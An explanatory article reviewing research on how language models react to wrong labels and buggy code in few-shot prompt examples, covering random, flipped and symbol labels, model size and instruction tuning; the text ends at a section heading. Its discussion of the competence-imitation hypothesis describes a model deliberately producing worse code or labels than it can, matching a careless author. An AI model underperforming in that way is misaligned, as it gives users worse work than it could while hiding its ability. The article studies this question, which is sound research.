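# How language models respond to wrong labels and buggy code in their prompt examples

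## What prompt examples are, and why a wrong one is ambiguous

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to give high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model extends it one token at a time. A person can therefore get a task done by writing a prompt whose likely continuation is the answer. A common way to do this is to write a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one.

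Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), on prompts that held several input-output pairs, called demonstrations or examples, followed by one more input. A prompt with several demonstrations is a few-shot prompt, while a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for roughly 10 to 100 demonstrations. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed, whereas in fine-tuning developers adjust them on thousands of labelled cases. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3's score rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as would fit.

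A short few-shot prompt for sentiment classification (deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) might look like this:

```
Review: The soup was cold and the waiter was rude.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Friendly staff, and the best bread in town.
Sentiment: positive

Review: We waited an hour and left hungry.
Sentiment:
```

By the last line the pattern is clear, and the most likely next word is "negative". To get a clean score, researchers often don't let the model write freely. *Structured Prompting* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to join the demonstrations and the new input into one text, look up the probability the model gives each permitted label at the end, and count the most probable label as its answer. The prompt above works without an instruction, but other prompts put a short one before the pairs. An example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)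 opens with "Fill in the dots", then lists English words with their French translations. The last English word is "cheese", and the model should supply "fromage".

Code prompts work the same way. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced OpenAI's Codex model and tested it on Python functions. The model received a function's first line and a docstring, which is a plain-English note on what the function should do, and had to write the rest. A demonstration in this setting is a finished function:

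```python
def first_items(items, n):
    """Return the first n items of the list."""
    return items[:n]

def count_even(numbers):
    """Return how many of the numbers are even."""
```

A good continuation would be `return sum(n % 2 == 0 for n in numbers)`. The partial code is the unfinished function that the model has to continue. Here it is only a first line and a docstring, but a programmer may also write part of the body before asking the model to finish it.

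Demonstrations are still commonly used. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for Claude users, recommends a few well-made examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It also advises varying the examples so that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns.

### What the model already knows and what the examples add

A model's prior is the answer it would give from its training, without demonstrations. The label mapping is the rule that links inputs to labels in the demonstrations. In the restaurant prompt the two agree, since any competent model already connects cold soup with the word "negative". Researchers therefore cannot tell from a correct answer to the third review whether the model used its prior or the mapping. To separate the two, they change the labels.

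One method is to give each demonstration a label drawn at random from the permitted set. The labels then follow no rule, although with two possible labels about half are correct by chance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried this on a range of models in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little.

Flipped labels follow a rule that reverses the usual one, so every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that scores 80% with ordinary demonstrations would score 20% if it followed the flipped rule perfectly. On a task with two labels, a score well below 50% therefore means that the model has followed the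 demonstrations against its prior, which is evidence of learning.

Unrelated labels are words such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning gives no hint of the task, so a model has to learn the mapping from the examples. Even labels that look meaningless may give a hint. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that models tend to associate even the digit 0 with "negative", so they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt.

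Pan and colleagues also supplied two terms for what a model may be doing with its demonstrations. Task recognition means using them to identify a task that the model already knows, and then answering from the prior. In the formal version, the model's answer depends on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, but not on which label sits beside which input:

P(answer | new input, pairs) = P(answer | new input, inputs, labels)

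If a model only recognises a task from its training, shuffling the labels among the reviews should change nothing. Task learning means picking up the label mapping from the prompt, so it depends on which label goes with which review. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open which of the two happens, and a footnote explains that their terms are meant to cover both.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

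A model that has only been through next-token training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further before release. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models, describes the steps. In instruction tuning, developers continue the training on pairs of a user's instruction and a suitable response. In preference tuning, which often follows, they train on a preferred and a rejected response to the same instruction. Wei and Zhou's blog post about the flipped-label study, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), gives a typical instruction-tuning item, which asks for the sentiment of "This movie is great" and has "Positive" as its answer.

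An item like that could push the model in either direction, because it gives practice at inferring a task from the prompt but also reinforces the ordinary meaning of "positive". An instruction-tuned model is still a text predictor, since instruction tuning also trains it to predict the next token. But in the texts it was trained on most recently, questions get good answers.

Base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction, so *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives the base model three worked question-and-answer pairs before the test question. The instruction-tuned model gets the question alone. Demonstrations are therefore nearly necessary for base models but optional for instruction-tuned ones. Newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may not have learned only from human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated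 texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule out that their training text contained output from other language models.

### Three readings of one wrong label

Prompt examples can leave the task ambiguous even when all of them are correct. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tests this with sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. Each sentence is labeled only X or Y, so X could stand for either feature. A clear instruction resolves the ambiguity, as do further examples that have one feature without the other. For comparison, the paper uses an ideal learner that guesses until the examples leave only one possible task, then answers perfectly. This learner relies on every label being correct, so a single wrong one could make it rule out the task the user meant.

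Suppose, then, that the prompt has a single demonstration with a surprising label:

```
Review: Friendly staff, and the best bread in town.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A wonderful evening from start to finish.
Sentiment:
```

The user may have meant "positive" and typed the wrong word. If so, they want ordinary sentiment labels, and the right answer to the next review is "positive".

Or the user may want a reversed labelling scheme, perhaps because the word is a code in an older database or because they are testing whether the model follows examples. The right answer is then "negative", and a model that "corrects" it fails the task.

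Or the label may come from a careless labeller who hardly read the reviews. The right answer is again "positive", because the model should not copy the carelessness, but the other labels are less useful than they would be if the user had slipped only once. Take a lukewarm review, "The food was fine." After a single slip, the user's other labels still show where they draw the line between positive and negative, and the model should follow them. If the labeller was careless throughout, the labels don't show where that line is, and the model would do better to rely on its own judgement.

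More demonstrations help to tell these readings apart, though not always in the obvious way. As a toy calculation, suppose that 94 users in 100 use the label words normally but get one label in twenty wrong, 5 label by tossing a coin, and 1 deliberately reverses the labels and makes no mistakes. Bayes' rule weights each reading by how common it is and how well it predicts the labels. If every label in the prompt is the reverse of the normal one, the probabilities are as follows:

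| Contrary labels in the prompt | Ordinary scheme with slips | Careless labeller | Reversed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 30% | 12% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 1% | 38% | 61% |

The starting shares are invented, and different ones would shift the points at which the most probable answer changes. On these shares, the answer the user most probably wants for the next favourable review is "positive" after one or two contrary labels and "negative" after three. But after two contrary labels, the same labeller would already be more likely to write "negative" next, with a chance of 66%, because a coin-tosser writes it half the time. In the second row, then, giving the user what they want and predicting how the text continues call for different answers.

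A wrong demonstration in code is less ambiguous. Suppose that `first_items` above returned `items[:n - 1]`, one item too few. The docstring still specifies the first n items, so hardly anyone would conclude that the user wants the shorter list. It is unclear whether a good programmer made one mistake or a bad programmer wrote the file, but the user wants a correct `count_even` in either case.

### Two hypotheses about the model

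According to the task-inference hypothesis, a model uses demonstrations to infer which task the user has in mind, then does that task as well as it can. If so, a wrong demonstration harms the answer only to the extent that it misleads the model about the task.

Under the competence-imitation hypothesis, a model matches the quality of the demonstrations, even when it could do better. A careless label or a bug would then lower the quality of its answer even when the task is clear.

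The second idea follows naturally from how developers train these models. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) reports that Dolma, an openly published training corpus, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A corpus that large includes writing by both careful and careless people, so a model that predicts it well might learn that an author who has just made mistakes will probably make more. Chen and colleagues reasoned similarly that if Codex produces code that resembles its training data, a user whose own code has subtle mistakes may get suggestions that look good but are wrong.

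An experimenter testing for imitation first has to know that the model can do better. Chen and colleagues treat a model as capable of a task if, for example, a better prompt or a little fine-tuning gets it to do the task. They call a model misaligned when it gives the user something worse although it could have produced what the user wanted and could tell that the user wanted it. A model that lacks the ability is merely incompetent. Buggy code from a weak model after buggy examples is therefore little evidence of imitation unless the same model writes better code after good examples.

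Flipped labels mainly help test whether a model infers the task from its examples. If it does, whether the errors follow a rule should matter more than how many there are, and a prompt with every label flipped should change the model's answers more than one with random labels. Consistently following the flip is a sign of skill, because a model must know the right answers to get every one wrong.

An experimenter can test this more directly by stating the task in plain words and leaving the wrong demonstrations in place. The damage should shrink under task inference, because the instruction removes the doubt about the task, but much of it should remain under competence imitation. The kind of mistake the model makes is also evidence. If the examples contain off-by-one errors and the new function fails in some unrelated way, the model may have matched a general level of skill. If the same off-by-one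 error comes back, simple copying of the nearby text would explain it, without any guess about the task or the author.

Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that buggy examples are so unlike the training data that the model performs badly, as it might after any strange input. They thought this unlikely for common kinds of bugs, since public code is full of them. The possibility is harder to rule out for labels. A model that scores 50% on a two-label task after seeing randomly labeled examples could be imitating the random labeling or could have lost track of the task, and either would produce the same score.

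## Random labels: when correctness matters little and when it matters a lot

In 2022, random labels seemed to lower scores only rarely, which would make a 50% score after random labels a minor puzzle. Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), all now outdated. Five were base models. The sixth, MetaICL, was a copy of GPT-2 Large that its developers had trained further on many labelled tasks, using prompts made of demonstrations. Min and colleagues scored each model in two ways, direct and channel, which makes 12 set-ups.

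Direct scoring is the usual procedure of picking the most probable permitted label after the new input. In channel scoring every label comes before its input, and the researcher compares how probable the *input* is after each label. With k demonstrations (x1, y1) to (xk, yk) and a new input x, the two rules are:

```
direct:   pick the label y with the highest P(y | x1, y1, ..., xk, yk, x)
channel:  pick the label y with the highest P(x | y1, x1, ..., yk, xk, y)
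```

To classify "We waited an hour and left hungry", channel scoring puts the label "negative" after the demonstrations and measures how probable the whole sentence is after it. It then does the same with "positive" and picks the label that makes the sentence more probable. By Bayes' rule, both methods would give the same answer for a perfect predictor if all labels were equally common, but for real models the choice of method matters a good deal.

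### A small drop in twelve set-ups

Min and colleagues tested models on 26 datasets. In 16 of them the model classified texts with a fixed set of labels, such as hateful or harmless, and in the other ten it chose among written answers. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data, and they repeated every run with five different draws. For GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter model, limited resources restricted them to six datasets and three draws.

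They measured accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks and macro-F1 on the classification tasks. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of texts that should get the label and do. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores badly, even when that answer is usually right.

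Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every set-up, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The drop stayed small when Min and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 32, and when they replaced bare prompts with hand-written ones. Scores hardly rose after the eighth demonstration, whether the labels were right or random. In ordinary supervised training, more labelled data keeps helping, because the model learns the link between input and label from it. Min and colleagues suspect the models were learning only simpler things from the demonstrations, for which eight examples are enough.

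Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice. It lost nearly 10 points in classification but still scored higher than it did without demonstrations.

Their explanation amounts to task recognition, meaning the demonstrations only have to show the model what the task is. This fits the task-inference hypothesis well, since a prompt full of wrong labels can still make clear that the task is sentiment classification.

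### What the demonstrations contribute

If pairing inputs with correct labels adds so little, something else in the demonstrations must account for the gain. Min and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of the demonstrations at a time, with MetaICL and GPT-J on nine of the datasets.

To test whether the inputs matter, they replaced the demonstration texts with random sentences from a news corpus and still drew the labels at random from the task's label set. Scores fell by a further 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. On multiple choice, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse than with no demonstrations. Scores for MetaICL with direct scoring, the fourth set-up, hardly changed.

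One experiment tested the label set by keeping the proper inputs but using random English words as labels, so a sentence about a Finnish company might be labeled "unanimity". Performance fell 5 to 16 points with direct scoring but at most 2 with channel scoring. This makes sense because direct scoring depends on the model expecting "positive" or "negative" as the next word, whereas channel scoring supplies those words to the model.

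Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied the label set in more detail by asking three base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to sort descriptions of animals into dog, cat, bird and fish. Without demonstrations, the models gave the correct word a probability of 0.2% or less. Eight correctly labelled demonstrations raised that to between 33% and 82%. When only the four permitted words are compared, however, Pythia-1B, a small research model, picked the right animal 80% of the time without demonstrations and 78% with them. It learned from the examples which words to write, but it did not get better at telling animals apart.

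The last ingredient is the format, meaning the alternation of input and label. When Min and colleagues removed either the labels or the inputs from the demonstrations, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. When the demonstrations alternated unrelated sentences with random labels, MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit in classification. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, a Mistral model needed the labels too, and did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two models that take audio as input kept to the required answer format just as well after the researchers shuffled the labels among the recordings.

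Newer models seem to need the inputs in demonstrations less, at least when the prompt names the task. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned models 32 film-review demonstrations, each with an instruction to do sentiment analysis and output only "positive" or "negative". They then replaced reviews with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. Accuracy fell only mildly, and it barely changed for the newest models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5. The instruction already specified the task and the labels, so the models had less to learn from the reviews.

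The same experiment also produced a large drop in accuracy with no wrong labels. Qiu and colleagues edited the reviews to reverse their sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated each label to match. When all 32 demonstrations were edited this way, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The share of correct labels is therefore not a reliable guide to how much a prompt will hurt accuracy. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

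### What the averages hide

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets can conceal large effects in some of them. They reran the experiment on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and changed several choices that look minor. They used direct scoring by default and reported accuracy where Min and colleagues had reported macro-F1. These are some of GPT-J's accuracies, in per cent:

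| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Shuffled labels | Random labels | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 75.5 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 29.6 | 71.0 | 44.8 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| Do two medical questions match? | 49.5 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 44.9 |

On film reviews, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 37 points, to far below its score with no examples. Across the published GPT-J results, the average loss works out to about 19 points, compared with the 0 to 5 that Min and colleagues reported. This average leaves out one dataset whose row repeats another's numbers.

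Yoo and colleagues defined two measures to replace the judgement that a drop looks "small". Sensitivity is the slope of a straight line through the scores. If s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels and y is the accuracy, they fit

y = β0 + β1 · s

and call β1 the sensitivity. In their set-up it averaged 0.309, so each 10-point fall in label correctness cost about 3 points of accuracy. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for hate speech.

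The second measure is the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER, which is the share of the demonstrations' benefit that depends on correct labels:

GLER = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

Here "gold" is the score with correct labels. Suppose a model scores 50 without examples, 80 with gold labels and 74 with random ones. Examples with gold labels add 30 points, and switching to random labels loses 6 of them, so GLER is 6/30 = 0.2. The model keeps four fifths of the benefit with random labels, much as in Min and colleagues' results. On a task of sorting questions by type, GPT-NeoX scored 21.2% with no examples, 67.4% with gold labels and 42.6% with random ones, a GLER of 0.54.

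GLER works badly outside such tidy cases. Yoo and colleagues limit it to between 0 and 1. On film reviews, GPT-J's raw ratio would be about 2.5, because random labels lowered its score more than gold labels raised it, and the limit cuts the ratio to 1. On hate speech, gold labels made GPT-J worse than no examples, so the ratio is negative and GLER becomes 0, although random labels lowered the score by 16 points. It helps to read GLER alongside the scores for gold labels, random labels and no examples.

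Most of the gap between correct and entirely wrong labels on the hate-speech task may have little to do with matching labels to posts. Yoo and colleagues put this gap at as much as 80 points for GPT-J in their text, but their full table shows 80.5% with correct labels and 14.0% with wrong ones, a gap of 66 points. Without examples, GPT-J had 89.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 47.2, which is what a model gets by giving every post the most common label. Prompts drawn from such data carry that label on most demonstrations. Making every label wrong removes it from all of these demonstrations, so a model that leans towards whichever label is frequent in the prompt will be wrong nearly every time. Shuffled labels, which keep the original proportions, gave GPT-J 87.7%, higher than the 80.5% with correct labels.

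This effect would have been smaller if measured by macro-F1. On the same data, replacing gold labels with random ones lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 16 points but its macro-F1 by only 4. The two papers disagree partly because they use different metrics.

To address this problem, Yoo and colleagues reran the imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations. The average sensitivity was lower but still substantial, at 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. They also consistently replaced each label name with a letter, number or unrelated word, and the models did better than with random labels. So these models, both from before 2023, made some use of the pairing between inputs and labels, even when the label names were unrelated to the task.

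Film reviews make a better test of competence imitation than hate speech, because favourable and unfavourable reviews are about equally common. After demonstrations with every label wrong, GPT-J scored 49.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 33.7. GPT-J had reached 90% accuracy with correct labels, so consistently following the reversed labels would have given it about 10%. Imitating a labeller who tossed a coin would have given it about 50 on both measures. Giving every review the same label produces about 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 33, which matches GPT-J's scores. GPT-J was evidently no longer telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so the fall in its score is not evidence that it was imitating a careless author.

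### Why some set-ups look immune

If a model cannot do a task with correct labels, random labels cannot make it much worse. GPT-J's 50.9% on pairs of medical questions is no better than guessing, so the tiny gap between correct and random labels there doesn't show whether GPT-J attends to labels. Yoo and colleagues checked this across their datasets by subtracting the score for random guessing from the score with correct labels. On the tasks with a sensitivity below 0.1, the models barely beat guessing. Min and colleagues mention in a footnote that direct scoring with three of their models was not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, and they give those results less weight in the rest of the analysis.

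Channel scoring also makes models less sensitive to wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a model scoring a whole sentence relies more on its training than on the prompt, because the sentence is long. Halfway through a review, the preceding words help the model predict the next one far more than a label many lines earlier does. The difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative" then comes mainly from the ordinary meaning of the label word at the start of the sentence. This explanation fits Min and colleagues' finding that nonsense labels lowered a channel scorer's results by at most 2 points.

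Calibration helps in a different way, by correcting for the prompt's bias toward certain labels. Calibrate Before Use measures this bias by running the same demonstrations with an empty input, such as "N/A". Suppose the empty input gets 80% for "positive" and 20% for "negative", and a real review gets 70% and 30%. Dividing the review's probabilities by these baselines gives 0.875 and 1.5, so the calibrated answer is "negative". Wrong labels often change how frequent each label is in the prompt, and calibration can remove that part of the damage. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, it lowered sensitivity and generally raised accuracy, most clearly for the larger GPT-NeoX.

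Yoo and colleagues compared bare prompts with prompts that described the task, for instance by asking "Is the following review positive or negative?" before each text. The fuller description lowered sensitivity without lowering accuracy, as the task-inference hypothesis predicts. Adding more demonstrations raised both sensitivity and accuracy.

### How far the claim holds

Min and colleagues qualified their findings more carefully than many later summaries do. They reported a gap of nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news with GPT-J, and said that a few hate-speech datasets were also outliers. They noted that their experiments covered only classification and multiple choice, and cited an early version of Yoo and colleagues' work as a reason to study the question further. They also found that random labels did less harm when drawn in the dataset's true proportions, which reduced GPT-J's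 average drop under channel scoring from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

The two studies can be compared almost directly on the financial dataset. With channel scoring, Min and colleagues' largest loss from random labels was the 14 points on this dataset. With direct scoring and slightly different prompts, Yoo and colleagues found that GPT-J's macro-F1 fell 36 points, from 55 with correct labels to 19 with random ones.

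Yoo and colleagues compared five models from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters on six datasets. Sensitivity to wrong labels rose with size up to about 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, although accuracy with correct labels kept rising. The smallest models looked less affected by wrong labels, but this is probably due in part to a floor effect, since weak models also do badly with correct labels.

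Results from 2025 and 2026 are similarly mixed. In Liu's four-animal task, accuracy was 45% to 73% with random labels, against 78% to 92% with balanced correct ones. Llama-3.2-1B lost only 5 points, Pythia-1B lost 32, and Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, lost about half its accuracy. Random labels in a four-way task are right only a quarter of the time, which may explain part of the difference from 2022. Liu also used only eight demonstrations and a few hundred test cases per condition. Accuracy was lowest when every demonstration had the same wrong label, falling to 0% in all three models. In a two-animal version of the task, a gap of 40 points remained after calibration.

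*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) contrasts with Min and colleagues' finding that always-wrong labels are better than no demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% over eight classification tasks without examples and 79.3% with eight correct ones, but consistently flipped labels lowered its accuracy instead of raising it. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested small state-space models, a different design that carries a running summary of the text forward as it reads. Two of them, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, gained little from correct labels in a random-label test. Yet they could still learn a rule from labels in another test, where the labels were flipped, the models were scored on the flipped rule, and more examples brought larger gains.

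Small models therefore do not always ignore label correctness. They largely do with channel scoring, averaged over many tasks, and on tasks they cannot do anyway. But correctness does matter for GPT-J with direct scoring on film reviews, and for Qwen3-8B on four animals. Randomly labelled prompts have become an easy point of comparison. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses one as a baseline and a correctly labelled prompt as the ceiling, which makes sense only if correct labels help.

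Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the 26-dataset test on the largest models of 2026. A small model's score that barely changes is weak evidence against competence imitation, because a model has to detect that labels are careless before it can imitate the carelessness. The largest models should detect it more easily, especially when a prompt flips every label, which creates a consistent pattern.

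## Flipped labels: model size, instruction tuning and number of examples

Flipped labels are easier to interpret than random ones because they make the demonstrations directly contradict the prior. Most later work on them builds on a 2023 experiment by Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, who tested five families of models, all now outdated. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in four sizes, from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also made InstructGPT, which was further trained to follow instructions, and Codex, which was for code. It did not publish the sizes of the models in these two families, so the researchers assumed their order by size. Google's PaLM had 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM was the instruction-tuned version of each.

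Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label, or 32 for a task with two labels. The prompts marked the text only with "Input" and "Output" and did not describe the task, so the model had to infer it from the examples and from label words such as "Positive Sentiment". The researchers flipped the labels on a growing share of the demonstrations, from none to all, and scored the model's answers on 100 test items per dataset against the original labels. They used six datasets and left out a seventh because it has six labels.

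A score well below 50% indicates that a model followed the demonstrations. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. Wei and Zhou's blog post gives nearly the same figures for a different model, code-davinci-002, probably by mistake. The smaller models' scores stayed roughly level and often did not drop below chance even when all the labels were wrong. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that only large enough models can override their priors.

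GPT-3 does not fit this conclusion well. Even the version with 175 billion parameters fell only to about 50%. The researchers counted every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behaved alike, which comes close to defining size by the result. The drop may have stopped there partly because the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on two of the datasets even with correct labels, and a model that doesn't know the right answers can't reverse them. One of these datasets was about duplicate questions and the other about whether one sentence follows from another. The largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both.

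PaLM allows a cleaner comparison, because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%. The exception in all the families was a dataset of sentences to be sorted into subjective and objective, where scores dropped in models of every size. The researchers could not explain why. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the models had weak priors about which sentences count as "objective", so the flipped labels had less to override.

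### Reading a score as a share of flipped answers

A score of 22.5% is easier to interpret as a share of reversed answers. Suppose that a model gets a share *a* of the items right with ordinary labels, and that flipped demonstrations make it reverse a share *f* of its answers, whether or not those answers were right. It keeps its original answer on the rest. Its new accuracy is then

a′ = (1 − f) · a + f · (1 − a) = a − f(2a − 1)

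and solving for *f* gives

f = (a − a′) / (2a − 1)

For text-davinci-002, f = (0.903 − 0.225) / 0.806, or about 84%. Out of 1,000 test items, the model would get 903 right with ordinary labels, 97 right if it reversed every answer, and about 225 right if it reversed 84% of them.

This is an approximation, since the two scores are averages over six datasets and the share of reversed answers probably varied between them. The formula also assumes two labels, but the models, particularly the small ones, sometimes gave answers that were not permitted labels. Flipped examples might also make a model worse at the task itself, which would change some of its answers for reasons unrelated to the new rule.

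The formula is least informative near 50%, because a model that scores 50% always gets f = 50%, even if it wrote the same label every time, as GPT-J apparently did on film reviews. A score far below 50% has fewer explanations. text-davinci-002 scored that low, so it had mostly picked up the reversed rule, as the task-inference hypothesis predicts. If it had only been producing careless output after careless-looking input, it would have scored around 50%.

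Partly flipped prompts would separate the two hypotheses better. Suppose that 8 of the 32 labels are wrong. A model that infers the task should ignore the errors and stay near 90%. A model that matches its labeller's error rate would reverse a quarter of its answers and fall to about 70%. Liu tried something similar in 2026 by varying how many of eight animal descriptions were labelled "cat" and then testing the models on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy fell steadily as the "cat" labels increased, which looks more like error-matching. But "cat" also became a more frequent label, and a model that favours frequent labels would produce the same decline. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right with seven "cat" labels, but 0% with eight, when none of the labels was "dog".

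### Labels with no meaning

A model may fail to follow flipped labels because it cannot learn a mapping from examples, or because its prior interferes with a mapping it could otherwise learn. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested the first possibility by replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. Adding more examples also helped the large models more than the small ones.

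On some datasets the ability appeared suddenly as models grew. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters scored close to chance with unrelated labels, and PaLM with 540 billion scored well above it. Two smaller Codex models were near chance on this task and on detecting hate speech, while the largest scored over 80%. On easier tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, even small models beat chance with few examples.

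The largest Codex model performed similarly whether the symbols were numbers, letters or names of fruit, and when each assignment was reversed. To check that the model was learning from the texts, the researchers replaced every word in the inputs with another word from the same prompt. The largest models then did no better than chance on nearly every dataset, since there was no longer a meaningful link between text and label.

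Flipped labels are harder for models to follow than unrelated ones such as "foo" and "bar". When flipped-label answers were scored against the flipped rule, nearly every model did worse than it did with the unrelated labels. The largest difference was 74 points, for text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, on film reviews. This model could learn that "foo" stood for negative, but its prior stopped it from using "positive" that way.

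The same researchers also tested the models on a task where prior knowledge could hardly help. Each input was a list of numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum of the numbers was above a threshold that the prompt did not state. With lists of 16 numbers, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. But the three sizes of PaLM did about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers, so a larger model was not always better at learning from examples.

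Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested a mapping that no model could have seen in training. They took 109 private work messages that two of them had exchanged and asked models who wrote each one. Every model except an instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B beat chance, and larger models did better. Even 2023 models with 7 billion parameters could therefore learn something from labels alone.

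### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

PaLM and Flan-PaLM differ only in instruction tuning, so comparing them shows its effect. The tuned models did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters beat the base model of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter base model. With flipped labels, the tuned models followed the examples less than the base models did, and Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance at any size, even when every label was flipped. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves the learning of mappings from inputs to labels but strengthens the prior even more.

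A model might have good reason to doubt a single flipped label, but it should not still doubt the labels after 32 examples. With the invented shares from the earlier toy calculation, 32 flipped labels would make it practically certain that the reversal was deliberate. When Flan-PaLM kept to the ordinary labels, it was failing to infer the task. This was not competence imitation either, because a model imitating the labeller would have followed the flipped labels.

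Other kinds of instruction tuning may have less effect. text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions, yet it was the model that followed flipped labels most closely. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between them. Flan-PaLM was tuned on about 1,800 tasks with ordinary label words, which gave it a lot of practice using words like "positive" in their usual sense.

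Jerry Wei also led *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), in which the researchers tried to undo the effect. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. The training included no flipped labels.

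They then tested the models on datasets that neither round of tuning had used, with four demonstrations per label. They flipped the test labels along with the demonstrations, so a high score means that the model followed the flip. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM scored far below chance, as a model would if it stuck to the labels' ordinary meanings. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 for the one with 62 billion and 34.0 for the one with 540 billion. The symbol-tuned models matched or beat the base models without instruction tuning.

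Even after these gains, the average was not significantly better than chance, although the models clearly followed the flipped labels on a few datasets, including the subjective-or-objective one. Symbol tuning therefore made the models rely less on their priors but did not reliably reverse their answers. It also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on tasks with ordinary labels by 6 to 7 points, while the larger models gained slightly.

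Fine-tuning a model on the flipped task works better than giving it only demonstrations. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tests this on Navigate, a puzzle in which the model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, a model with only demonstrations struggled severely. Fine-tuned models did significantly better, especially those that also had demonstrations in their prompts. Changing the weights can therefore shift the model's prior.

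### A metric that is always zero

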